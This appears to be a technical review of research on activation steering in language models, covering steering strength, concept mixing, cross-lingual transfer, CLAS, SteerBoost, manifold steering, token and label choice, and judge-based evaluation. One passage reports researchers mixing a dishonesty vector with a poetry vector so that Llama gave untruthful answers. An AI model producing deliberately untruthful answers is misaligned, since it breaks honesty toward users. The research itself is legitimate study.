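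In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when steering is too weak or too strong. They steered three small models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They computed vectors using difference in means, which they tried at 45 strengths, and a linear probe, which they tried at 18. A judge model sorted the resulting 1.4 million texts into three outcomes. In their example, the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the concept is the use of emojis. With too little steering, the model gives an ordinary definition. With the right amount, it gives the definition with a few emojis, and with too much, it writes only emojis.

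The toy model suggests why strong steering ruins the text. With $\varepsilon = 100$, the two activations become (63, 81) and (61, 82). The difference between them is still (2, −1), but it is now tiny compared with the activations. Llama models rescale activations to a standard size before each attention step, which would make these two almost identical. The model would then have little information left about the prompt.

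As the strength rises, the share of successful texts first grows and then shrinks. Fan and colleagues found a broad range of useful strengths for some concepts, while for others a small increase in strength was enough to go from no effect to nonsense. The prompt mattered too, but less than the concept. Overall success rates ran from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates understate how well steering works at a good strength, since they appear to pool all strengths, including those too weak or too strong to work.

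Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Personas and topics reached 13% to 27%. The fears and personas in the *Science* paper are closer to the second group, so they may be somewhat easier to steer than surface features. The comparison is loose, because Fan and colleagues steered at a single block and did not use RFM vectors.

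They also report that on two of the three models, probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times as large as difference-in-means vectors did. Some of this gap may be due only to vector length, because they did not scale their vectors to length one. A vector a twentieth as long needs a coefficient 20 times as large to produce the same shift.

The star-rating experiment is the best evidence that $\varepsilon$ can adjust the strength of steering gradually, since the average rating rose smoothly with $\varepsilon$ on both models. Beaglehole and colleagues rescaled each model's coefficients to run from −1 to 1, so the curves show the shape of the response but not how much steering each model needed.

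The team takes the curve to mean that steering can produce moderately positive and moderately negative reviews. That is plausible, but the average could also rise smoothly if individual reviews jumped from one star to five. Fifty one-star reviews and fifty five-star reviews average three stars, and so do a hundred three-star reviews. The spread of ratings at each coefficient would be better evidence than the average.

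The search took Hsu and colleagues almost three hours per task for Llama 3.1 70B, even though they used a single coefficient for all blocks and tuned it on only ten prompts. A separate coefficient for each block might work better, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

### Mixing concepts

A program can steer towards two concepts at once by adding their vectors together at every block, each with its own weight:

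$$c_\ell^{\text{mix}} = a\, c_\ell^{(1)} + b\, c_\ell^{(2)}$$

In the first version of the paper, the team made Llama give untruthful answers in poetic English. They weighted poetry at $a = 1.2$ and dishonesty at $b = 1.0$, then applied a coefficient of 0.4 to the mixture, which adds 0.48 of the poetry vector and 0.40 of the dishonesty vector. If the two vectors are at right angles, the combined shift has a length of about 0.62, almost the same as the 0.6 used for the sample poems without dishonesty. The team may have found that the model tolerates a shift of about that size, whatever concepts it combines. If so, each added concept would leave less room for the others. ScienceBlog mentions another mixture from the *Science* paper, a conspiracy theorist who talks like Shakespeare.

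According to the first version, two 2024 papers, by Stolfo and colleagues and by van der Weij and colleagues, had reported that combining vectors at the same block fails. Beaglehole and colleagues count their own success at combining vectors as an advantage of their method. Their sample answers show that mixing is possible, but not that RFM is the reason, since the earlier papers also used different models, concepts and strengths. A fair test would combine vectors for the same pairs of concepts, once with vectors from difference in means and once with vectors from RFM.

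Mixing is most likely to go wrong when the two vectors overlap. Adding the mixture raises the projection on the first concept by $\varepsilon\,(a + b\,k)$, where $k$ is the projection of one vector onto the other. Suppose $a = b = \varepsilon = 1$. If the vectors are at right angles, $k$ is 0 and each projection rises by 1, as intended. If $k$ is 0.6, each rises by 1.6, which may be too much. If $k$ is −0.6, as it might be for a timid mood and a boastful one, each rises by only 0.4 because the two concepts largely cancel. A researcher can calculate $k$ before generating any text and adjust the weights, but this only corrects the projections at the block where the program adds the vectors. The later blocks are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two vectors may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

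For this reason, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues replace fixed vectors with a nonlinear classifier in *Beyond Linear Steering*. They train the classifier to recognise several attributes from an activation. While the model runs, the method computes the classifier's gradient at the current activation and moves the activation in the direction that makes the wanted attributes more likely. RFM, by contrast, uses the same direction whatever the current activation is. Oozeer and colleagues also built two benchmarks for combinations of tones and debating styles, and their method beat strong baselines on three families of models.

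### Other languages

The first version of the paper contains many examples of steering from one language to another. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B questions in English while adding a vector for Mandarin, which they had computed from half-finished translations, and the model answered in Mandarin. For a question about what one can buy in a grocery store, the unsteered English answer started with milk, yogurt and cheese. The steered answer was about supermarkets in China and included steamed buns and fried dough sticks.

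So the vector changed more than the language. It seems to represent something like "a text written in Mandarin", including the setting such a text tends to have. This makes the effect a little less mysterious than if a single vector could translate, because the model can already write Mandarin and the vector only has to push it to do so. That would not fully explain the effect, because the method also worked when the team asked the model to rephrase a given sentence, which required it to keep the meaning while being steered.

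The English "conspiracy theorist" vector also worked when the request was in Chinese, and UC San Diego lists Hindi as well. A vector that depended on particular English words should have failed in another language, so the result suggests that the model represents at least some concepts in a form that several languages share.

Other researchers have found similar transfer with other kinds of vectors. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tested vectors for relations such as "antonym" on Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts mixed examples of the relation with examples of translation, so the model could continue with either, and the researchers tested whether adding a vector made it more likely to continue with the relation. They did this first with English antonyms and then with Spanish ones, where some of the vectors came from English prompts. The effect was weaker in Spanish but followed much the same pattern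 across blocks. *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors* (2025) also reports control over the style of answers across languages, in a question-answering task.

*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) applied a steering vector from one language to another and found that it worked less well the more the two languages' activations differed. An English vector is therefore probably more reliable in Spanish than in a language that the model saw little of in training. Steering one concept successfully in Chinese also does not guarantee that the other 511 will work.

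### Strength that depends on the text

A fixed $\varepsilon$ steers every token with the same strength, regardless of how much of the concept is already in the text. UC San Diego's report on the *Science* paper listed adapting the steering to specific inputs as a next step. In April 2026, three of the paper's four authors and Brandon Hsu published a method for doing this, called Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS).

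CLAS keeps the concept vector and replaces the fixed coefficient with one that a program computes from each activation:

$$\varepsilon_{\ell,t} = s_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation of token $t$ after block $\ell$. The method learns the sensing vector $s_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$. In a toy model with $s = (0.2, -0.1)$ and $b = 0.1$, an activation of (3, 1) gets a coefficient of 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, and an activation of (−1, 2) gets −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.3. The program would strengthen the concept at the first token and suppress it at the second.

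Hsu and colleagues learned these numbers from ten prompts per task, each paired with a full answer that showed the desired behaviour. Training adjusts the sensing vectors and constants so that the steered model gives a higher probability to each next token of those answers. The model's weights and the concept vectors stay fixed. Training requires no generated text or judge model, so it is much faster than searching for a fixed coefficient.

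They compared the two approaches on 11 tasks with 50 test prompts each. The prompts did not mention the behaviour, such as answering in C++ or reasoning step by step, so the behaviour had to come from the steering. The accuracies below are averages over the tasks.

| Model | Fixed strength, RFM vector | CLAS, RFM vector | CLAS, random direction | Tuning time, fixed strength | Tuning time, CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
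| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 72.4% | 3,623 s | 168 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 65.6% | 10,604 s | 218 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 3,910 s | 195 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 46.5% | 2,130 s | 68 s |

The gains are large but uneven. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step school mathematics and from 43% to 65% on translation from English into Chinese or French. It rose only from 86% to 87.5% on shifting to positive sentiment, and fell from about 82% to 77% on pompous vocabulary. A fixed coefficient already does well with tone and style. Most of the 512 concepts in the *Science* paper are of that kind, so CLAS might not improve them much, though Hsu and colleagues did not test fears or personas.

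In the table's column for random directions, CLAS with a random direction beat the RFM vector at a fixed strength on Qwen2.5 7B, even though a random direction has nothing to do with the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sensing vectors and constants amount to more than 130,000 adjustable numbers. With that many, training can apparently find a useful way to vary the steering strength along almost any direction. CLAS is thus partly a form of fine-tuning, and only part of its advantage over a fixed coefficient comes from making better use of the concept vector. Still, the RFM vector adds between 12 and 22 percentage points over a random direction.

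Varying the strength is not enough by itself to improve results. Hsu and colleagues also tried DSAS, a 2025 method that multiplies a fixed strength by a probe's estimate of whether a text needs steering. DSAS did about as well as a fixed coefficient.

CLAS can also steer parts of one answer in different directions. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B filled in a form with several fields. Using a single sentiment vector at each block, CLAS shifted the sentiment of two fields in opposite directions and left a third, a copy of the original text, unchanged. A fixed coefficient could not do this because it would push the whole form the same way.

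### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues keep the fixed coefficient but find it with less computation. Their program, SteerBoost, uses the first few tokens of a steered answer to predict whether the finished text will show too little of the concept, express it successfully, or become incoherent.

The steered model writes up to six tokens. The program then runs the same tokens through the model without steering and compares the two sets of activations at several blocks. Since the text is identical, any difference comes from the steering. The program measures, for example, how far each activation moved and how closely the movement matches the steering vector's direction. An ensemble of decision trees, trained on labelled examples from the 1.4 million texts, turns these measurements into a prediction.

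On 30 concepts that were absent from the training data, the predictor scored a macro-F1 of about 0.72 for difference in means and 0.65 to 0.69 for probe vectors. F1 combines the share of predictions of an outcome that were right with the share of real cases of that outcome that the predictor found. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three outcomes. A perfect predictor would score 1, and random guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 0.33.

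The predictor was best at identifying excessive steering, detecting 87% to 93% of cases. It misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as steered too weakly, which is understandable because text with a faint trace of the concept is close to the border between the two. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, so excessive steering seems to be detectable almost immediately.

To find the right strength, SteerBoost ranks all the candidates, and the model writes full answers only for the most promising ones until one succeeds. With up to 20 full answers per prompt, this reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. That token count excludes the training data, which took many full answers and grades to produce, so SteerBoost is most useful for steering one model towards many concepts. Fan and colleagues tested it only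 on their three small models, and it may not be as accurate on a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Steering along a curve

Neither CLAS nor a better search helps if the concept does not lie along a straight line, as with the circle of months. If that circle were perfect, January and July would be opposite each other, and an activation halfway along the straight line between them would be at the centre. It would be equally far from all twelve months, so it would not represent April or any other month.

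Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested an alternative that follows the curve. They gave the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations after one late block for all questions with the same answer. This gave one point for each weekday, and they fitted a smooth curve through the seven points. They then compared two routes from one day to another:

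$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = g\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the average activations for the first and last day, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The first formula equals $h_0 + t\,(h_1 - h_0)$, which is steering by difference in means with $t$ as the control coefficient. In the second, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two days along the curve, and $g$ converts a position into an activation. If Monday is at position 0 and Friday at 4, then $t = 0.5$ gives position 2, which is Wednesday. In both cases, the program replaces the model's activation with the point on the route.

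Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line in a demonstration using weekdays. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Steering along the straight line also made the model favour words that are not days.

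Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the steered model's answer probabilities were from those it produces without steering, averaged over the whole route. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. The other three tasks gave similar ratios, and on average the distance was 2.8 times as large along the line as along the curve.

Two of those tasks used letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which do not loop. Their activations still lie on curves, and for ages the score was 5.21 along the curve and a worse 13.49 along the straight line. Ages come in degrees, so this result weakens the argument that fears and moods should be easy to steer because they also come in degrees.

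The researchers fitted the curve to ordinary activations, which could by itself explain why it leads to ordinary answers. They therefore also worked backwards, starting from a smooth sequence of ordinary answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The paths they found bent in much the same way as the fitted curve. For weekdays, the match was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

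Both routes end at the same point, however, so the curve helps only with the values in between. Someone who only wants the answer "Friday" can move the activation straight there. The method also needs examples at known positions along the scale, which yes-or-no labels for fear of marriage do not provide, and these tests measured the probabilities of short answers rather than the quality of whole paragraphs. Star ratings would be a good next test because they place each review on a scale from one to five. A curve through the five average activations could show whether the straight sentiment vector passes through three-star reviews or only mixes very good ones with very bad ones.

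## Choosing the token, the labels and the layers

All the steering methods so far depend on a choice of which activations to save. In January 2026, about three weeks before *Science* published the paper on universal steering, Davarmanesh and colleagues reported that for many concepts this choice determines whether steering works. They kept the 512 concepts and the training statements but changed the labels, the blocks they steered, and the token at which they read the activation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate rose from 49.3% to 94.8%. The success rate is the share of test questions that the steered model answers in keeping with the concept, averaged over concepts and then over the five classes.

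### Four tokens at the end of every prompt

Chat models wrap each message in extra tokens that show who is speaking. Every prompt to Llama 3.1 therefore ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. None of these tokens relates to a concept such as marriage or buttons, so any information their activations contain about the concept came from earlier tokens through attention.

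The *Science* team used the closing marker, which is the second-to-last token. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the extraction at each of the four tokens, using RFM and yes-or-no labels every time. The last row of the table shows their own method, which picks a token separately for each block.

| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
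| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Llama's success rate for fears is seven times as high two tokens before the closing marker as at the marker itself, so anyone who tested only the closing marker would have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears. Moods show the opposite pattern, with almost perfect results at the closing marker and 72.5% at the opening one.

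One sample answer hints at what goes wrong. When steered towards a fear of bacteria with the closing-marker vector, the model answered that the scariest thing in the world was being trapped in a never-ending nightmare. With the tokens chosen by attention, it named tapeworms in contaminated water. The closing-marker vector seems to have captured fear without its object. That would also explain why moods, which have no object, do so well at the closing marker. But it can't be the whole explanation, because experts also have a specific subject and they did better at the closing marker than at the opening one.

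The four older extractors are also sensitive to the choice of token. Difference in means steered 5.9% of fears at the closing marker and 72.5% at the opening one. Choosing tokens by attention raised its average over all classes from 42.1% to 74.4%, and RFM's from 49.3% to 78.2%. Difference in means, the simplest extractor, therefore beats RFM by 25 percentage points when it uses tokens chosen by attention and RFM uses the *Science* paper's token. When both use the same tokens, RFM leads by only four to seven points. Linear regression gained the least, from 40.2% to 50.8%.

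These preferences may not carry over to other models. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of extra tokens varies by model, which can change the best position for extraction.

### Choosing tokens by attention

In a block's attention step, the weights that a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens add up to one. Davarmanesh and colleagues add up the weights that fall on the prefix, for example "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". They treat the total as a rough measure of how much of the concept reaches the token. At block $\ell$, they read the activation of the token

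$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prefix}} w^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

where $w^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the weight that token $t$ assigns to token $j$ in prompt $p$. The candidates for $t$ are the four closing tokens, and $p$ runs over the 200 prompts with a prefix. Suppose that at block 10 the opening marker puts at most 0.4 of its weight on the prefix in any prompt, and the other three tokens never exceed 0.2. The software then uses the opening marker for block 10, and it may use a different token for block 11.

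Testing every combination is impossible. Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 blocks gives $4^{32}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion. At a thousand tests per second, this would take almost 600 million years, and each test requires generating and grading thousands of answers.

Most of the improvement doesn't require a different token at each block. Using the best fixed token for each class (the opening marker for fears and places, the closing marker for the rest) would give an average of 73.5%, compared with 78.2% when the token varies by block. Nearly all of that difference comes from experts, where the best fixed token reaches 54.7% and varying the token reaches 78.6%. However, finding the best fixed token requires steering trials, and the attention rule needs none. The rule mostly chose the opening marker for fears and the last two tokens for moods, in line with the table.

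The rule is a heuristic, and its success rate is sensitive to how the weights are combined across prompts. When the researchers averaged the weights instead of taking the maximum, the success rate fell to 73.1%, and for places it fell from 77.9% to 52.7%. This is odd, because an average should be steadier than a maximum, which depends on a single prompt. Attention weights also miss any information that travels indirectly. The statement's tokens can attend to the prefix, and a closing token can then get the prefix's information from them without putting any weight on the prefix itself.

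Still, the rule did better than choosing the token whose activation changes most when the prefix is added. The rule also needs a prefix, so someone would have to adapt it for the poetry prompts and the sentences about the two Newtons, which have none.

### Labels that measure the effect of the prefix

With yes-or-no labels, every prompt with the prefix counts as a full example of the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prefix about being afraid of snakes, which should greatly change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but may not change the answer to "What color is the sky?" If both prompts are labeled 1, the predictor is trained to treat an activation with almost no fear in it as a full example of fear.

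They therefore replace the 1 with the total attention weight that the chosen token puts on the prefix:

$$y_p^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prefix}} w^{(\ell)}_{t_\ell,j}(p) & \text{if prompt } p \text{ has the prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The question about fear might get a label of 0.5 and the one about the sky 0.1. These "soft labels" differ between blocks because each block has its own attention weights. RFM then looks for the direction in which activations change as the prefix's influence grows, so prompts on which the prefix has little influence distort the result less.

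On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised RFM's average from 78.2% to 94.8%. Personas improved most, from 62.7% to 93.6%, and fears rose from 72.7% to 91.5%, while moods fell from 99.0% to 96.9%. Linear regression gained more than RFM, rising from 50.8% to 83.5%. As with the star ratings, the usual forms of difference in means and PCA cannot use soft labels. Comparing RFM with a difference in means that gives more weight to strongly affected prompts would separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of RFM.

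The sample answers became more specific with soft labels. With yes-or-no labels, a model steered towards a fear of mushrooms described its fear as a slithering snake; with soft labels, it described its fear as a mushroom with a wavy cap. When steered towards a love of Anchorage, it recalled feeling at peace in Big Sur, California, with yes-or-no labels and in Anchorage with soft labels.

Part of the gain from soft labels could have come from trying more control coefficients. The researchers tried ten with soft labels but six with yes-or-no labels, and they kept the best answer to each question. When they tried the same ten with both kinds of label, the average for yes-or-no labels stayed at about 78%, so the extra coefficients do not explain the gain. The score for places fell from 78% to 73%, although the best of ten coefficients should do at least as well as the best of six of those ten.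 This drop reflects noise in the figures, so differences of a few points within a class mean little.

The larger models complicate the picture.

| Model | Prompts | Yes-or-no labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 400 | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,200 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 400 | 74.7% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,200 | 72.1% | 85.9% |

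With 400 prompts, soft labels lowered the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B by more than ten points. With 1,200 prompts, they matched yes-or-no labels overall but still did worse on personas, at 82.5% against 93.2%. Soft labels may need more data because the predictor has to learn differences of degree rather than just separate two groups. On Llama 3.3 70B, they helped with both 400 and 1,200 prompts. With 1,200 prompts, soft labels raised the success rate for fears to 66.9% on Llama 3.1 and 80.2% on Llama 3.3. Fears were still the hardest class on Llama 3.1, but on Llama 3.3 experts were slightly harder, at 77.5%.

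Davarmanesh and colleagues also report an advantage for soft labels on two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their samples include some failures. When steered towards a love of Bogotá or Cairo, the 14-billion-parameter model named Hangzhou as its favourite place. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Apparently, those vectors represented fondness for a city but not for a particular one, and the model gave its default answer.

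### Which blocks to steer

The study's third change is to steer only the blocks where the chosen token puts an unusually large share of its attention on the prefix. A long prefix will receive a fair amount of attention by chance, so the researchers use a permutation test. They shuffle the attention weights among the earlier tokens 500 times and count how often the prefix receives at least as much attention as it did before shuffling. If this happens in less than 1% of the shuffles, they treat the attention as significant.

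Suppose the test shuffles the attention weights of ten earlier tokens, and the three prefix tokens have the three largest weights. A shuffle has a 1 in 120 chance (0.8%) of putting those three weights back on the prefix, so this case would pass. The test excludes the weight that the chosen token assigns to itself. It also excludes the first token of the prompt, which tends to attract a lot of attention whatever it is.

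A block runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. The researchers repeated the test for every head and every prompt with a prefix. A block's "concept enrichment score" is the average number of passes. For 25 concepts, five from each class, they then compared steering the highest-scoring blocks with steering the same number of lowest-scoring blocks. Steering the highest-scoring blocks worked for far more concepts.

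But on Llama 3.1 8B, it worked best to steer every block except the first, which the researchers leave out because steering it makes the coefficient hard to tune. The 94.8% comes from a run that steered blocks 2 to 32 in this way, so choosing blocks contributed nothing to it. Of the 45.5 points gained, 28.9 came from the choice of tokens and 16.6 from the choice of labels. On Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 blocks worked best, and steering half of them worked about as well. Block selection can therefore reduce the number of changes to a large model without lowering success much, which might be useful if each change does some damage.

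The choice of blocks matters much more when a program steers only a few. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of picking one, two or three blocks for difference-in-means vectors without trial runs. It used six personality traits and measured the probability that a model gives the answer that fits the trait. On Qwen2.5 3B, steering the three blocks where the two sets of activations were easiest to tell apart lowered this probability from 64.3% without steering to 56.4%.

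Their own method subtracts the activations of each matched pair of prompts and picks blocks where these differences are widely scattered. One version reached 79.7% on the same model. It first scales every difference to length one, even though they argue that the size of the differences matters. Across five models and three numbers of blocks, this version beat the earlier method LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and lost 4. The version that keeps the lengths won 7 and lost 7. On the Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, few choices of blocks noticeably changed the results.

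### Where concepts sit in a model

Davarmanesh and colleagues also used the enrichment scores to map the 512 concepts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were highest in blocks 5 to 20 and close to zero in the first and last few blocks. Fears, places and moods had similar profiles, while experts and personas varied more from one concept to the next.

In the larger models, only a small share of the blocks had high scores, mostly towards the front in Llama 3.3 70B and towards the back in the two Qwen models. Someone who steers Qwen at the same relative depth that worked in Llama could therefore miss the high-scoring blocks. For places and personas, Llama 3.3 70B had two clusters of high scores, one in blocks 10 to 40 and another in blocks 65 to 75.

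The map shows where closing tokens attend to the prefix, which is not quite the same as where the model stores the concept. Each block adds its output to the activation it receives, so information that arrives at block 15 can still be present at block 30 even if no token attends to the prefix there. This may be why steering nearly all the blocks works so well even though many have low scores.

Other studies mostly agree on steering in the middle of the model, or a little before it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on block 50, but got better results applying them at block 33. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tested vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposed features on three model families and found a broad effective region in the middle. But it tested only the middle third of each model,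 so it cannot show that the other blocks are worse.

By contrast, concepts that amount to a single word of output have to be steered in the late blocks. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered factual answers, such as "Paris" in place of "London", on Gemma 2 2B. Steering at block 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at block 13 had no effect. A fear has to influence many words, so steering it probably works better when many blocks are left to work it into the reply. To change a single word, the vector must point towards that word in a form that the readout layer can use, and this form appears only in the late blocks.

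### Telling a poor extraction from an absent concept

When steering fails, the model may lack the concept, or the researcher may have extracted the wrong vector. Billa offers a test for concepts with one-word answers. It applies the model's readout layer to the activations of earlier blocks, as if the model ended there, and counts how often the correct word ranks first. It then trains a separate small neural network for each block to detect the answer in forms that the readout layer cannot use directly.

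If both the trained network and the readout layer fail, the concept is probably absent at that block, and Billa argues that no steering method will work there. If only the trained network succeeds, the information is present but difference in means will not capture it. If both succeed, steering should work. Across 24 pairs of possible answers and five models, concepts with higher readout accuracy were also easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Billa suggests abandoning difference in means if readout accuracy stays below 5% at every block, and expecting it to work if accuracy exceeds 10% at any block.

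An ordinary probe's accuracy is a much poorer guide to where steering will work. One of Billa's probes classified activations with more than 93% accuracy at every block, yet steering at the early blocks had no effect.

A fear of buttons has no single correct word, so the readout test does not apply to it directly. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, instead measure how cleanly the two sets of activations separate:

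$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{V_{+} + V_{-}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference in means before scaling, and $V_{+}$ and $V_{-}$ are the total variances of the activations with and without the concept. In the earlier four-prompt example, the activations were (1, 10) and (1, −4) with the concept and (0, 2) and (0, −2) without it. The difference in means is (1, 3), so the ratio is 10 / (49 + 4), or about 0.19. If the activations were instead (1, 4) and (1, 2) with the concept and (0, 1) and (0, −1) without it, the difference in means would be the same, but the ratio would be 10 / (1 + 1) = 5.

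Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known concept direction, where the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely difference in means recovered that direction. A low ratio is therefore a reason to suspect the extraction before the model. A high ratio is weaker evidence that the extraction worked, because adding a prefix to half the prompts separates the two sets by itself.

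Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the average activations had a correlation of −0.05 with steering success. But their measure does not divide the gap by the variance, so it would be the same for the two four-prompt examples. They also graded whole answers, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai measured multiple-choice probabilities, and the ratio may not predict success as well for open-ended text.

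A steering vector that works on average can still fail on individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering shifted 29% to 43% of test questions in the wrong direction, depending on how the researchers wrote the prompts. A few failed answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

For open-ended concepts, the most direct way to check whether a model can express the concept is to ask for it in the prompt. When Bas and Novak told Llama 3.1 8B to be a public figure such as Marie Curie, its answers scored 89.1 out of 100 for resemblance, so the model clearly had the knowledge. When they instead steered it with a difference-in-means vector at block 15 alone, the score was 51.4. They concluded that it is hard to supply knowledge through steering if that knowledge is not already active. But Davarmanesh and colleagues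 reached 93.6% for personas on the same model by changing the tokens and labels and steering nearly every block. The two studies scored answers differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but Bas and Novak's low steering score looks more like the result of poor extraction than a limit of steering.

If the prompt works but the vector does not, the quickest next step is to extract the vector again at a different token. The forward pass already computes the activations of all the closing tokens, so saving four takes hardly more time than saving one. If the prompt also fails, the model may lack the concept, and a better vector is unlikely to help.

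## Measuring whether steering worked, and whether a prompt would do as well

The success rates for the 512 concepts come from a test that Beaglehole and colleagues designed and Davarmanesh and colleagues reused. Each class of concept has its own five questions, and the model answers them very briefly, in 20 words or fewer in the published samples. A model steered towards a fear has to name the scariest thing in the world, or describe a movie villain based on its worst fear. One of the questions for moods is how the model is feeling today. A model steered towards an expert has to say what kind of problem makes it forget to eat or sleep, one steered towards a lover of a place has to say where it last felt completely at peace, and one steered towards a persona has to describe its work so that a five-year-old can understand it.

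GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judges each answer, giving it 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The steered model answers each question once at every control coefficient on a short list, and the researchers keep only the highest mark for each question. They generally choose the list so that the smallest coefficient is just large enough to change the answer and the largest produces incomplete or incoherent text. A concept's score is the average of these marks over the five questions.

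The 94.8% that Davarmanesh and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B is the share of questions on which steering succeeded, although they describe it as the share of concepts steered. If steering succeeded on four out of five questions for every concept, the score would be 80%, even though no concept would have succeeded on all five.

### Keeping the best of several answers

Keeping the highest mark raises the score, possibly by a lot. If each answer independently had an 11% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass with six coefficients would be $1 - 0.89^6$, or about 50%, close to the 49.3% that Llama 3.1 8B scored with the *Science* paper's settings. With ten coefficients, a 26% chance per answer would give a score of about 95%.

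Neighbouring coefficients tend to produce similar text, so real answers are not independent, and the true pass rates are probably higher than this. When Davarmanesh and colleagues tried four extra coefficients with yes-or-no labels, the average stayed at about 78%, whereas independent answers would have raised it to about 92%. But the extra coefficients were all larger than the original six, so they may mostly have produced broken text.

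Fan and colleagues counted every answer at every strength and got success rates of 11% to 23%. They used different models, concepts and vectors, but much of the gap between their figures and 94.8% could come from the difference in counting methods. Someone who has to use one fixed coefficient should expect a success rate somewhere in between.

*AXBENCH*, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, handles this better. They try 14 steering strengths on ten requests per concept, choose the best strength using five of the requests, and report the score on the other five, so a lucky answer among the first five isn't counted in the reported score.

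### What the judge model can miss

The judge in the 512-concept test marks each answer only for the concept, not for whether it makes sense. Nonsense is also easy to miss in 20 words. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered Llama towards being a number theorist, it said it got hooked by the question of whether the "asymptotic growth" of a zero of the Riemann zeta function dictates the distribution of prime numbers. The question is garbled, since a zero is a fixed number and doesn't grow. But the vocabulary is right, so a judge checking for a number theorist might well pass it.

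Other samples are doubtful for other reasons. The improved answer for fear of bacteria was about tapeworms, which are animals. The improved answer for Elon Musk was about coding a new app or launching a startup, which would fit many other people. For "aesthetician", the model spoke as a skincare expert, but the class is supposed to cover academic fields, so the word more likely refers to a philosopher of art and beauty. GPT-4o, the judge, could have marked these answers wrongly, but the samples don't include its marks, so we can't tell whether it did.

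*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which introduces the SteerEval steering benchmark, warns that judge models can be biased, that their scores depend on the wording of their instructions, and that they may give too much or too little credit for fine details. Those details matter a great deal for fears and places, where concepts differ only in their object. For example, a lenient judge would accept a vector that produces general dread as a vector for the fear of buttons.

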